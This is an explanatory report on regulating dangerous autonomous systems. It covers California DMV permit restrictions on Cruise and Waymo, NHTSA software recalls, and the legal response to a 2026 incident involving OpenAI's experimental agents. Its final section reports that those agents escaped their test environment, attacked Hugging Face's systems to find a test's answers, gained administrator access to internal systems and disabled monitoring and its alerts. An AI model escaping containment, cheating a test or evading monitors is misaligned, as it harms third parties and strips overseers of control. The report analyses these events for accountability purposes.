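On 10 December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, after putting more than $10 billion into Cruise since 2016. That was over $4,700 for every dollar in fines. Fines a hundred times larger would still have equalled only about 2 per cent of the investment.

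The whole $10 billion should not be attributed to the suspension, since GM might have given up on robotaxis anyway. GM said that growing the business would take too much time and money in an increasingly competitive market, and Cruise had been losing large sums before the crash. Some of Cruise's technology also survives in Super Cruise, GM's driver assistance system.

But the suspension left Cruise without driverless service in California for more than 13 months, and elsewhere it got only as far as driving with people behind the wheel. Waymo kept its permits and continued to grow. It drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, and by September 2025 it was providing more than a million trips a month in California, according to the California Assembly. Some of the competition that GM complained of had developed while Cruise's driverless cars were idle. The lost time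 probably hurt Cruise more than any of the fines, and the DMV imposed the suspension without going to court.

### What the DMV changed in April 2026

The DMV published a first draft of new rules in August 2024, while Cruise was still under suspension. It revised them twice after public comment and adopted them on 28 April 2026. Under the new section 228.22, it can now restrict a deployment permit when the circumstances do not call for full suspension. The California DMV lists four examples:

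- cutting the number of cars a company may run each day in a given area
- excluding places, road types or weather conditions from the permit
- shortening the hours of operation
- requiring a test driver or support worker in the car.

The list is open-ended, and the California DMV also mentioned speed limits when it announced the rules. The first item is the remedy it had to negotiate with Cruise in August 2023. To get a restriction lifted, a company must submit data describing how it has dealt with the problem, and the DMV must lift the restriction once satisfied.

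To restrict a permit immediately under this section, the DMV must find an "imminent hazard". The same finding now justifies immediate suspension. An imminent hazard is an operating condition with a "substantial likelihood" that a severe injury may occur, or that an existing one may get worse, unless operations stop or shrink before an investigation can be completed. This ties the emergency to the length of the investigation, so the DMV has a stronger case for acting first when it understands less about a dangerous fault and will need longer to find the cause.

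The DMV has narrowed its own power to suspend a deployment permit immediately. Under the 2023 rule, it could do so if it decided that the cars were "not safe", a phrase the rule didn't define. It must now find a likelihood of severe injury. For less urgent dangers, a new ground lets the DMV act after 30 days' notice if it has good cause to find an "unreasonable risk". The law firm Covington pointed out in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) that the rules don't define that phrase, so the DMV keeps plenty of discretion in these less urgent cases.

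The DMV kept misrepresentation as a ground for suspension and broadened it. Under the 2023 rules, misleading information unrelated to safety was a ground only if it appeared in the permit application. Now it is a ground if it appears in anything the company sends the DMV, including crash data and answers to questions, although the DMV must give 30 days' notice before it acts.

A company has five days to request a hearing after an immediate order, and the DMV must hold the hearing within 21 days of the request. As in 2023, the director or a DMV employee appointed by the director runs the hearing. The company bears the burden at a hearing on a suspension, but the rule does not assign the burden the same way for a restriction. This may make little difference in practice, since the company still has to satisfy the DMV before the restriction ends.

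When an order comes with 30 days' notice, the company has ten days to request a hearing. If it does, the DMV must hold the hearing before the order takes effect, and must postpone the order if it has not decided by then. An operator facing an ordinary suspension can therefore keep driving while it contests the order, but not when the DMV finds an imminent hazard or a misrepresentation about safety.

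#### Notices of noncompliance

AB 1777, a 2024 state law, created the notices that police have been able to issue since 1 July 2026. An officer who stops a driverless car has nobody to ticket, so the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers or hands it to someone from the company at the scene. If there is no traffic stop, for instance because the car has already driven on, the officer sends copies to the DMV and the company within 72 hours.

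A notice carries no fixed penalty. The California Assembly contrasted this with an ordinary traffic ticket, for which a human driver pays a fine and, after enough violations, loses their licence. The Assembly also found it unclear what the DMV would do with the notices, or how police could check that a company had forwarded one. Checking is mainly a problem after traffic stops, because the DMV then depends on the company to forward the notice.

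The notices still give the DMV a record of dangerous driving that doesn't come from the operator, and a series of them for the same mistake would support a restriction. A company that fails to forward a notice breaches the deployment rules, and the DMV can suspend its permit for that breach alone after 30 days' notice.

### Waymo's freeway restriction

Waymo began offering freeway trips to the public in November 2025. On 18 May 2026 some of its cars drove into active construction zones on freeways. The company paused freeway rides in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami and recalled its software. Its cars were returning to freeways by 29 July, according to *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026).

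Despite the fix, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November. The next day another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which officers drive slowly ahead of the traffic to hold it back. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that one officer had to swerve in front of the car to slow it down. Waymo said that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, and nobody has reported any on Interstate 280.

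On 11 November, six days after Waymo's cars entered the closure on Route 101, the DMV restricted both the company's deployment permit and its driverless test permit. With Cruise, the DMV had acted 22 days after the crash and 11 days after receiving the full video. The public learned of the Waymo restriction on 17 November. If Waymo received the order on the day it took effect, its five days to request a hearing had run out by then. Waymo did not publicly contest the decision and said it was working with the DMV to resume freeway driving.

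#### Was there an imminent hazard?

The DMV based its finding on "recurring incursions" into construction zones where workers, vehicles and equipment were present. The recurrence is central to the case because a single wrong turn into an empty lane would be weak evidence that someone was about to suffer a severe injury. Waymo had already identified the problem, changed its software and returned its cars to the road before they made the same kind of mistake again. Road workers on a closed freeway have good reason to assume that traffic will not reach them, and they have little time to get away from a car at freeway speed.

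Waymo described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents", and by its own figures it has a low rate of injury crashes. That record is relevant to whether robotaxis should be on the road at all, but it doesn't answer the DMV's point, because a fleet can be safer than human drivers on average and still be dangerous in one situation that its software handles badly. Better evidence for Waymo would be the number of closed work zones its cars had encountered and avoided. If they had avoided thousands, a handful of failures would be much weaker evidence of a substantial likelihood of severe injury. Neither Waymo nor the DMV gave this figure when announcing the restriction.

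It is also a little unclear whether the DMV had restricted Waymo's permit before. A DMV spokesperson told reporters that the November incidents had happened despite "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after the events of 18 May, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). But a California Assembly paper for a hearing on 8 June listed only two companies that the DMV had ever acted against, Cruise and Pony.ai. The earlier restrictions were more likely Waymo's own pause or an informal agreement with the DMV. If so, the DMV tried cooperation first with Waymo, as it had with Cruise in August 2023, and issued an order when that failed.

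#### What Waymo has to show

To return to freeways, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within its permitted operating conditions. The DMV will decide after reviewing the company's corrective measures. If it finds remaining deficiencies or new reasons for concern, the restriction stays in force, MyNewsLA reported. The restriction has no expiry date, and as of 18 November the DMV had given no timeline.

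The DMV hasn't published a pass mark, such as a number of work zones the cars must handle without a mistake, so Waymo has to guess how much evidence is enough. A fixed test would be fairer to the company, but it might also be easier to pass without fixing the fault. Waymo's summer software update presumably did well in the company's own tests, but it failed on Route 101 a few months later.

Waymo can still collect evidence on freeways because the DMV restricted only driverless operation there. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo plans to continue freeway testing with a trained specialist in the car. The car can then approach a real work zone, and the specialist can take over if it can't handle it.

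Waymo also stopped carrying passengers on freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. Together with the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles County, these were all the markets where it had used freeways, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Cruise had also chosen to pause operations outside California in 2023. An operator that runs much the same software everywhere would find it hard to explain why a hazard in California was acceptable in Arizona, and a serious crash there would have looked far worse after the DMV's finding. The wider pause is voluntary, so Waymo can end it in Phoenix without the DMV's agreement, which it needs to return to freeways in Los Angeles.

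### What a partial restriction does that a suspension cannot

A restriction harms the company less than a suspension does, so the DMV can use it earlier. In August 2023 the agency faced a series of incidents and had no formal power that seemed proportionate. Shutting down Waymo's whole California service over the events of November 2026 would have been hard to justify, because it would have stranded a very large number of passengers over a problem on one type of road. Excluding freeways made some trips longer but left the rest of the service running. A regulator whose only power is drastic tends to wait until someone gets hurt before using it, which the DMV did not have to do with Waymo.

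The company also stays in business while it fixes the problem, keeping its revenue and staff and continuing to collect data from its cars on city streets. Cruise lost nearly all of that, and a robotaxi operator with less financial backing might have closed within weeks. A regulator that wants safer robotaxis, and not just fewer of them, has reason to avoid that outcome when the fault is narrow.

A restriction disrupts the operator's business less than a suspension, so it also puts less pressure on the operator. Waymo can run for months without freeways, as it largely did before November 2025, so it has less reason to hurry than Cruise had. The DMV may also settle for a restriction when a suspension would be safer. City streets have work zones and emergency vehicles too, so if the cars misread barriers and patrol cars in general, keeping them off freeways prevents only the fastest and most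 dangerous mistakes. The DMV evidently judged that the lower speeds on city streets made a restriction sufficient, though its public statement did not explain why.

A restriction works only if the DMV can identify where the danger lies. With Waymo, it could point to a type of road. After Cruise's crash at Fifth and Market, this would have been harder, because a pedestrian can fall in front of a car on any street. The DMV could have ordered Cruise to put a safety driver in every car, a restriction listed in the 2026 rules. But that would have been close to what Cruise could still do under the suspension, and limiting where or when its cars could drive would not have dealt with the missing footage. To narrow a permit safely, the DMV has to rely on the operator's own account of where its cars go wrong, and by October 2023 it no longer trusted Cruise to provide one.

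## Federal defect investigations and recalls of driving software

The California DMV's order took Waymo off freeways in one state. NHTSA's authority covers the whole country, but the agency does not issue operating permits to robotaxis, so it cannot suspend them. Its main power after an incident is to make a manufacturer recall a vehicle or part with a safety defect. Between April 2023 and November 2026, Cruise and Waymo filed eleven recalls of their driving software, all without a formal order from NHTSA.

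### What counts as a safety defect

A manufacturer must report and remedy any defect that involves an "unreasonable risk of accident, death, or injury", according to NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020). This duty applies even if nobody has been hurt and the manufacturer was not careless. The law covers vehicles and "motor vehicle equipment". Cruise and Waymo file their recalls under equipment, naming the automated driving system as the defective item.

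It is harder to say when a risk from driving software is unreasonable. Companies often compare their cars with human drivers. In February 2024, Cruise gave NHTSA data showing that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than people do. NHTSA asked for a recall anyway, according to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024). Waymo likewise considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before recalling its software for the same fault. A good average does not make a particular fault reasonable if the company can correct it. No court has had to rule on the comparison with human drivers, because both companies chose to recall their software.

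Rare faults can also lead to recalls. Cruise estimated that a crash like the one in October 2023, with a risk of serious injury, could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. That is farther than anyone drives in a lifetime, but Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA's *PE25013 Open Resume*, the notice that opened an investigation into its cars. At Cruise's estimated rate, a fleet driving that much would have such a crash between once every five weeks and once a year.

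### From a complaint to a court

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation starts with the information it receives, which in 2019 included 75,267 consumer complaints and manufacturers' regular reports of injury claims, warranty repairs and other signs of trouble. Robotaxi passengers don't own the cars and rarely know what went wrong, so crash reports and news stories matter more for robotaxis. *NHTSA's Process for Issuing a Recall*, an archived guide, sets no minimum number of reports for an investigation. According to the law firm Honigman's *Part I Navigating NHTSA*, staff score a possible defect by its frequency, its severity and how easily a driver could detect it.

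In October 2025, NHTSA opened a defect investigation after a single news report that a Waymo car in Georgia had driven around a stopped school bus while students were getting off. The agency reasoned from the fleet's mileage that there had probably been other such incidents.

Most investigations begin with a preliminary evaluation. NHTSA sends the company a list of questions, and the company has about six weeks to answer. Staff then close the case, obtain a recall or move to an engineering analysis, a more detailed technical study. Older NHTSA slides list targets of four months for the evaluation and 12 months for the analysis.

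If NHTSA staff conclude that a product has a defect, they normally ask the company to recall it. If the company refuses, the agency can issue an initial decision that a defect exists, hear the company's response and any public comments, and then issue a final decision ordering a recall. If the company still refuses, the government must prove the defect in a federal district court, which examines the evidence afresh. That can take years, and the government can lose. It sued General Motors in 1983 over brakes that could lock on its 1980 X-cars, and a judge ruled for the company in 1987.

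### Why companies file before NHTSA orders them to

A manufacturer that determines its product has a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days, even if no one has asked. In 2019 the agency oversaw 966 recalls but conducted only 88 formal investigations. NHTSA explained that manufacturers often chose to recall after discussions with its staff.

A company's discussions with NHTSA can involve a good deal of pressure. In December 2023 two Waymo cars in Phoenix, a few minutes apart, hit the same pickup truck, which a tow truck was pulling backwards at an angle. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo considered such an encounter exceptionally rare. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) lists five dates on which the company discussed the collisions with NHTSA. On the last, 7 February 2024, Waymo's Safety Board decided to file the company's first recall.

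Filing a recall may also be the easiest way for a company to end an investigation. NHTSA had been investigating Cruise's hard braking since December 2022. In July 2024, it asked Cruise to file a recall based on software changes the company had already made, so that the agency could close the case. The recall required little more than paperwork. Refusing could have led to a more demanding investigation and a public dispute while Cruise was trying to win back regulators' trust.

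### Recalling a fleet that has one owner

In an ordinary recall, the manufacturer writes to owners and asks them to take their cars to a dealer, but some never do. Cruise and Waymo own all the cars they have recalled, so they have no outside owners to notify and can install new software remotely. They must still file a defect report that gives the number of vehicles, describes the defect and the danger, lists the events that led to the recall decision, and explains the remedy and its schedule. NHTSA publishes these reports, which often describe a software fault in more detail than the company's public statements do.

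A remote fix can be quick. On 21 May 2024 an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley. The software had given the pole a low "damage score", and the car's map showed no hard road edge between the pole and the driving surface. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), every car had new software and a new map by 6 June, 16 days after the crash and four days before the date on the report.

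A recall can also come months after the software has been fixed. NHTSA began an evaluation in May 2024 after Waymo cars had hit gates and chains across roads. Waymo reported 16 such collisions, none with injuries, in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). The corrected software had reached the whole fleet by 26 December 2024, but Waymo did not decide on a recall until May 2025.

Cruise also updated every affected car before its recall report, making the update on 25 March 2023, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029*, and issuing its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) in April. The cars could misjudge the movement of articulated vehicles, such as long buses with a joint in the middle, and one had collided with such a vehicle.

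| Recall filed | Company | Cars | Defect | When the fix reached the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Cruise | 300 | Misjudged articulated vehicles | Before filing |
| November 2023 | Cruise | 950 | Pulled over after a collision when it should have stayed still | Test cars with safety drivers only; driverless cars were already idle |
| February 2024 | Waymo | 444 | Misjudged a vehicle under tow at an angle | Before filing |
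| June 2024 | Waymo | 672 | Could hit poles within the roadway | Before filing |
| August 2024 | Cruise | 1,194 | Braked unexpectedly with traffic close behind | Before filing |
| May 2025 | Waymo | 1,212 | Hit gates, chains and similar barriers | Before filing |
| December 2025 | Waymo | 3,067 | Set off again while a school bus was still stopped | Before filing |
| May 2026 | Waymo | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for floods on faster roads | No final fix at filing; limits on service instead |
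| June 2026 | Waymo | 3,871 | Drove into freeway work zones | About two weeks after filing |
| November 2026 | Waymo | 4,488 | Drove into closed freeway lanes | No fix by 30 November; no freeway service |
| November 2026 | Waymo | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | Before filing |

In seven of the eleven recalls, the company had updated every affected car before it filed. NHTSA's involvement may have prompted the company to act sooner, but those recalls themselves did not remove any defective software from the road.

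Central software updates can spread a fault as quickly as a repair. Waymo's cars had long been programmed to avoid blocking buses. On 20 August 2025 the company produced a software release with a new method of predicting what other road users would do, and most of the fleet had it by mid-September. Together, the two features could lead a car waiting behind a school bus to calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. The improvement to prediction had therefore created a dangerous fault in every city at once. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first known case to 22 September.

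### Shrinking the service when no fix exists

A company can restrict where its cars drive until it is able to repair their software. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour speed limit detected flood water that it might not be able to cross and drove into it at reduced speed. The same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather controls to keep cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) treats these restrictions as an interim remedy while the company develops a final one.

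NHTSA acknowledged the interim measures but marked the recall "Remedy Not Supplied" and required an amended report. A company can therefore begin a recall before it has a repair, but it cannot close the recall by calling a smaller service area the repair.

Cruise recalled its driving software in November 2023, after a crash that October. The software had classified the crash as a side impact, for which pulling over was the normal response. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the company had already installed a corrected version in its supervised test cars and promised to install it in its driverless cars before they returned to the road. The recall did not take the driverless cars off the road, because they were already idle.

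In November 2026, Waymo chose the narrower limit of keeping its driverless cars off freeways. It announced two recalls on 20 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), nine days after the DMV's freeway restriction. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported that each appeared to cover the entire fleet. Waymo had already corrected the software that failed to keep cars stopped when police directed traffic by hand. It had no correction for the problem with closed freeway lanes, so staying off freeways was the interim remedy.

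The recall probably makes Waymo's voluntary freeway pause outside California harder to reverse. Waymo has told a federal agency that its software has a safety defect on freeways everywhere, and the law requires the company to provide a remedy. If Waymo resumed freeway trips in Phoenix without a remedy, NHTSA could seek penalties for failing to carry out the recall. Waymo would still decide when a new version was good enough, because NHTSA does not approve software fixes before companies use them.

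### Fixes that did not hold

Waymo had already recalled its software for freeway work zones in June. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cases in Phoenix in April, five of them on one day, in which cars drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into planned construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving, made changes and then lifted the restriction. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane, which led Waymo to pause freeway rides.

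Waymo attributed this to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognize the construction zone. Fixing the first fault means changing the car's priorities, while fixing the second means improving its perception. The update addressed both and made cars slow down when they might be in a work zone. Waymo installed it between 16 and 29 June. Freeway operations began to resume on 25 June, before all the cars had the update, although press reports of the return are dated late July.

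Rivers reported that Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. None involved a collision or an injury. The June update had not removed the danger, and NHTSA had no test that the software had to pass before the cars went back.

Waymo's fix for illegal school bus passing had a similar history. Waymo updated its cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and believed they now performed better than human drivers around school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more incidents that month, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of those could have involved cars not yet updated, but that cannot explain the incidents on 12 and 14 January 2026, which the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is examining.

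On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the known school-bus violations happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no school-bus citation since March. The absence of citations is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than the cars' own records, which NHTSA can demand, because a citation requires a camera or a witness.

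### Time, staff and the power to stop cars

In 2020, NHTSA had just over 90 people working on defects in all the country's cars, trucks, tyres and child seats. Its organization chart then showed four divisions for general vehicle defects and one for heavier vehicles, but none for automated driving. The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General (2023) noted that the agency had been restructuring its defects office since 2016 so that it could investigate promptly.

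The robotaxi cases have run well past the four-month target. The evaluation of Cruise's hard braking took about 20 months to produce a recall, and the one on gates and chains took about a year. Two weeks after the October 2023 crash, NHTSA opened another evaluation, into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. It closed that one 15 months later, when the company no longer had any driverless cars on public roads. According to NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025), staff analysed 2,759 incident reports, all identified by Cruise. An investigator who depends on the company to find the relevant records needs time to check them and enough technical skill to notice what is missing.

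NHTSA can open an investigation quickly after a serious incident. On 23 January 2026, Waymo reported that one of its cars had struck a child near a school in Santa Monica that morning, causing minor injuries. The agency opened an evaluation that month, according to its *PE26001 Open Resume*, but opening an evaluation does not stop the cars from operating.

The limits of this power were clearest in Austin, where the school district wanted Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. In an NHTSA email of 24 November 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Tanya Topka asked whether the company had done so or planned to. Waymo declined the district's request, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. NHTSA sent Waymo formal questions on 3 December, with answers due on 20 January. California's DMV could have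 removed those hours from a permit, but NHTSA would first have had to establish a defect and order a recall.

Federal law forbids a manufacturer from selling a vehicle or part with a reported defect until it has fixed the defect, as Alex Ansley, head of NHTSA's recall division, reminded Waymo in 2024. The ban is a strong sanction against a carmaker with thousands of unsold cars, but it has much less effect on a company that keeps its cars and sells rides.

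#### The maximum penalties

Under eCFR's *Civil penalties for violations of specified provisions of Title 49* (current to August 2026), a company that fails to report or remedy a defect faces a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation and up to $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. Each vehicle counts as a separate violation. The penalty is for breaking the recall rules, so a company that reports and fixes a defect on time does not owe it.

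For Waymo's 4,488 cars, the maximum penalty would be about $125 million. The total is capped, so the maximum stops rising at about 5,000 cars. If Waymo grew to 20,000 cars, as it reportedly plans to, the most it could owe per car would fall to just under $7,000.

The penalty for ignoring NHTSA's questions is also $27,874, but it applies per day. One unanswered request would cost about $10 million over a year and take more than 13 years to reach the cap. Knowingly giving false information after certifying it as accurate carries a penalty of at most $6,823 a day, up to about $1.4 million in total. Cruise settled with NHTSA over incomplete crash reports for slightly more than that total.

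### What carries over to AI models

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can replace it for every user at once, much as Waymo updates its cars, or switch off a dangerous function while it works on a fix. A faulty update would also reach every user at once. If the developer has released the model's weights for download, it loses that control over the copies, as if Waymo had sold its cars and let the owners refuse updates.

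NHTSA's legal power covers only motor vehicles and their equipment, so it does not extend to frontier models generally. The agency can demand a recall of driving software because the software is part of a car. If a carmaker built a frontier model into its automated driving system, NHTSA could investigate that system, but it could not make the developer change the same model in a chatbot or a coding agent. Outside the European Union, whose AI Act includes a recall power, a frontier developer that finds a dangerous fault has no comparable duty to declare it a defect, publish its history and provide a remedy. SB 53 may require the developer to report an incident, but that duty does not include repairing the model.

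## Subpoenas, lawsuits and fines after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models left the environment where the company was testing them and attacked Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days. NHTSA can order a recall of a dangerous car, but no US agency could order OpenAI to withdraw a dangerous model or stop testing it. State officials wrote to OpenAI, sent it subpoenas and, in California, sued it.

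### The attack and OpenAI's accounts of it

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when the agents broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face's logs record about 17,600 attacker actions between 9 and 13 July, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). California alleges that roughly 700 agents took part. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion without OpenAI's help. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of the agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

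OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July and promised a technical report. It later said the security company CrowdStrike was checking its findings, while METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, were assessing how the models had behaved. By the time the report came out on 26 August, OpenAI attributed the attack mainly to an internal research model working under reduced safeguards (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company also conceded it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the attack.

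OpenAI first treated the attack mainly as a security problem, but it changed its explanation in September. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the attack to models that resorted to "misaligned strategies", meaning methods their developer did not want, to solve hard tasks. This matters for any legal remedy because a model that tends to behave this way may do so again in another test environment, even after the company repairs the flawed one.

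OpenAI says it has deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it, according to MyChesCo's *States Press OpenAI Over AI-Driven Security Breach*. That resembles a recall of one model, except that OpenAI alone chose the remedy and can reverse it.

### From a letter to a lawsuit

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after OpenAI's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | 0 |
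| 3 August | Fifteen states announce a letter to OpenAI | 13 |
| 21 August | Alabama announces a subpoena | 31 |
| Early September | California announces a formal investigation | About 45 |
| 25 September | OpenAI announces a pause in training its most capable models | 66 |
| 30 September | California serves a subpoena | 71 |
| 1 October | OpenAI's pause ends | 72 |
| 16 November | California sues | 118 |

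Fifteen states led by Iowa made the first joint response (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Their letter described "an imminent risk of substantial harm to our States" and possible breaches of consumer protection and data privacy law (City & State PA, 2026). The states urged OpenAI to stop the kind of testing that had led to the attack until it could show that it could test safely. The California DMV ordered Waymo to meet much the same condition before returning to freeways, but the states could only make a request.

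Alabama followed with a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or answers (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A subpoena can help a state build a case, but a company can keep training and testing its models while it responds.

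Bonta was also one of the officials who cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, in return for binding commitments that include an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI has said that its Safety and Security Committee can delay a release over safety concerns, and the same committee oversaw the company's review of the July attack. But the committee is part of OpenAI, so Bonta would need a court to hold back a model himself.

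The only general halt to training in this period was voluntary. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models from 25 September to 1 October, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). Training resumed the day after California served its subpoena. No official had ordered the pause, so OpenAI didn't have to show anyone outside the company that resuming was safe.

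### What California alleges

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group, the business it controls, in San Francisco Superior Court. His central claim is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. This partly counters popular accounts of "rogue" AI, since it would be harder to hold the company responsible if nobody could have predicted what the agents did.

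The California Attorney General's Office alleges a pattern of incidents, saying OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Agents also allegedly targeted foreign government databases holding health information and gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own systems. EconoTimes reports further allegations that agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a public software library, in May and June, and made about 17,000 edits to a site called DseWiki.

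The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the incidents were serious or how many tests OpenAI ran, just as a count of robotaxi crashes is hard to interpret without mileage. But it does suggest that the July attack was not a freak event.

California also alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. The state says OpenAI broke its internal policies and went ahead despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. According to Headwaters Wire, one alleged failure was the lack of the continuous monitoring described in OpenAI's published safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. According to Boone, Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts.

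The remaining allegation is that OpenAI obstructed the investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that the company withheld details of "the full universe of incidents" it knew about.

#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents act against the company's instructions or goals. He also said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to.

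The point about other labs has some support. According to Johnson, METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain them. That could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were reasonable by industry standards. It doesn't help much against the claim of deception, which depends on whether what OpenAI told the public was true.

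Bonta said that "whether it's a car or a toy," companies should not build or test dangerous things "without proper safeguards" (Barmann 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The same principle applies to robotaxis, but the DMV has written detailed rules on what a robotaxi operator must do before testing. No agency has done this for OpenAI's experiments, so a judge may have to decide which safeguards are proper.

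### What the state must prove

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice is "unlawful" if it breaks some other law. To prove a "fraudulent" practice, the state must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone or that a customer lost money. "Unfair" is a looser standard, under which courts have often weighed a practice's harm against its usefulness.

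The deception claim looks like the simplest part of the case, because the state can compare OpenAI's public statements with its internal records. But much depends on the exact wording of those statements. By the state's own account, OpenAI builds safeguards into the models it releases and deliberately removes them for some experiments. A promise about ChatGPT's safeguards might have been accurate even if the research models had none. A promise that OpenAI's experiments were isolated and constantly monitored would be much harder to defend.

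To win the public nuisance claim, California must show a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, affecting a considerable number of people. An attack on one company doesn't obviously meet that test. California argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anything connected to the internet, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself. To get an order about future conduct, Bonta must also show a continuing or threatened danger. OpenAI can respond that it has shut down the main model involved, but the state can cite the other incidents and the October disclosure about disabled monitoring.

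California courts have accepted nuisance claims over products before, but the process has been slow. Local governments sued lead paint manufacturers in 2000, won a judgment in 2014 and settled for $305 million in 2019. To win a final order, the state must show that its account is more likely true than not, so OpenAI wins if the evidence about its testing is evenly balanced.

### Emergency orders and SB 53

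Bonta has asked for an injunction, an end to the alleged nuisance, civil penalties and the surrender of profits from the disputed practices. Neither Headwaters Wire's list of remedies nor news reports of the filing mention a temporary restraining order or a preliminary injunction, either of which could restrict OpenAI before trial. The state can still request one later by filing a separate motion.

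A preliminary injunction would be the closest equivalent to a DMV suspension. When the state asks for one under the Unfair Competition Law and shows it will probably win, California courts presume that the danger to the public outweighs the harm to the company. The company can rebut this presumption by showing it would suffer grave or irreparable harm.

Even this route can be slow. In May 2020 California sued Uber and Lyft for treating their drivers as contractors. A judge granted a preliminary injunction 97 days later, but an appeals court suspended it while the companies appealed. That November, before the companies had to reclassify their drivers, voters approved a ballot measure that exempted the companies from the employment rules. OpenAI could also appeal an injunction and ask for it to be suspended during the appeal.

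Bonta appears not to have sued directly under SB 53, California's frontier AI law. The title page of his complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance section of the civil code. He seeks a penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation, which is the amount set by the Unfair Competition Law. A breach of SB 53 could still count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law, but press accounts of the suit do not describe such an argument.

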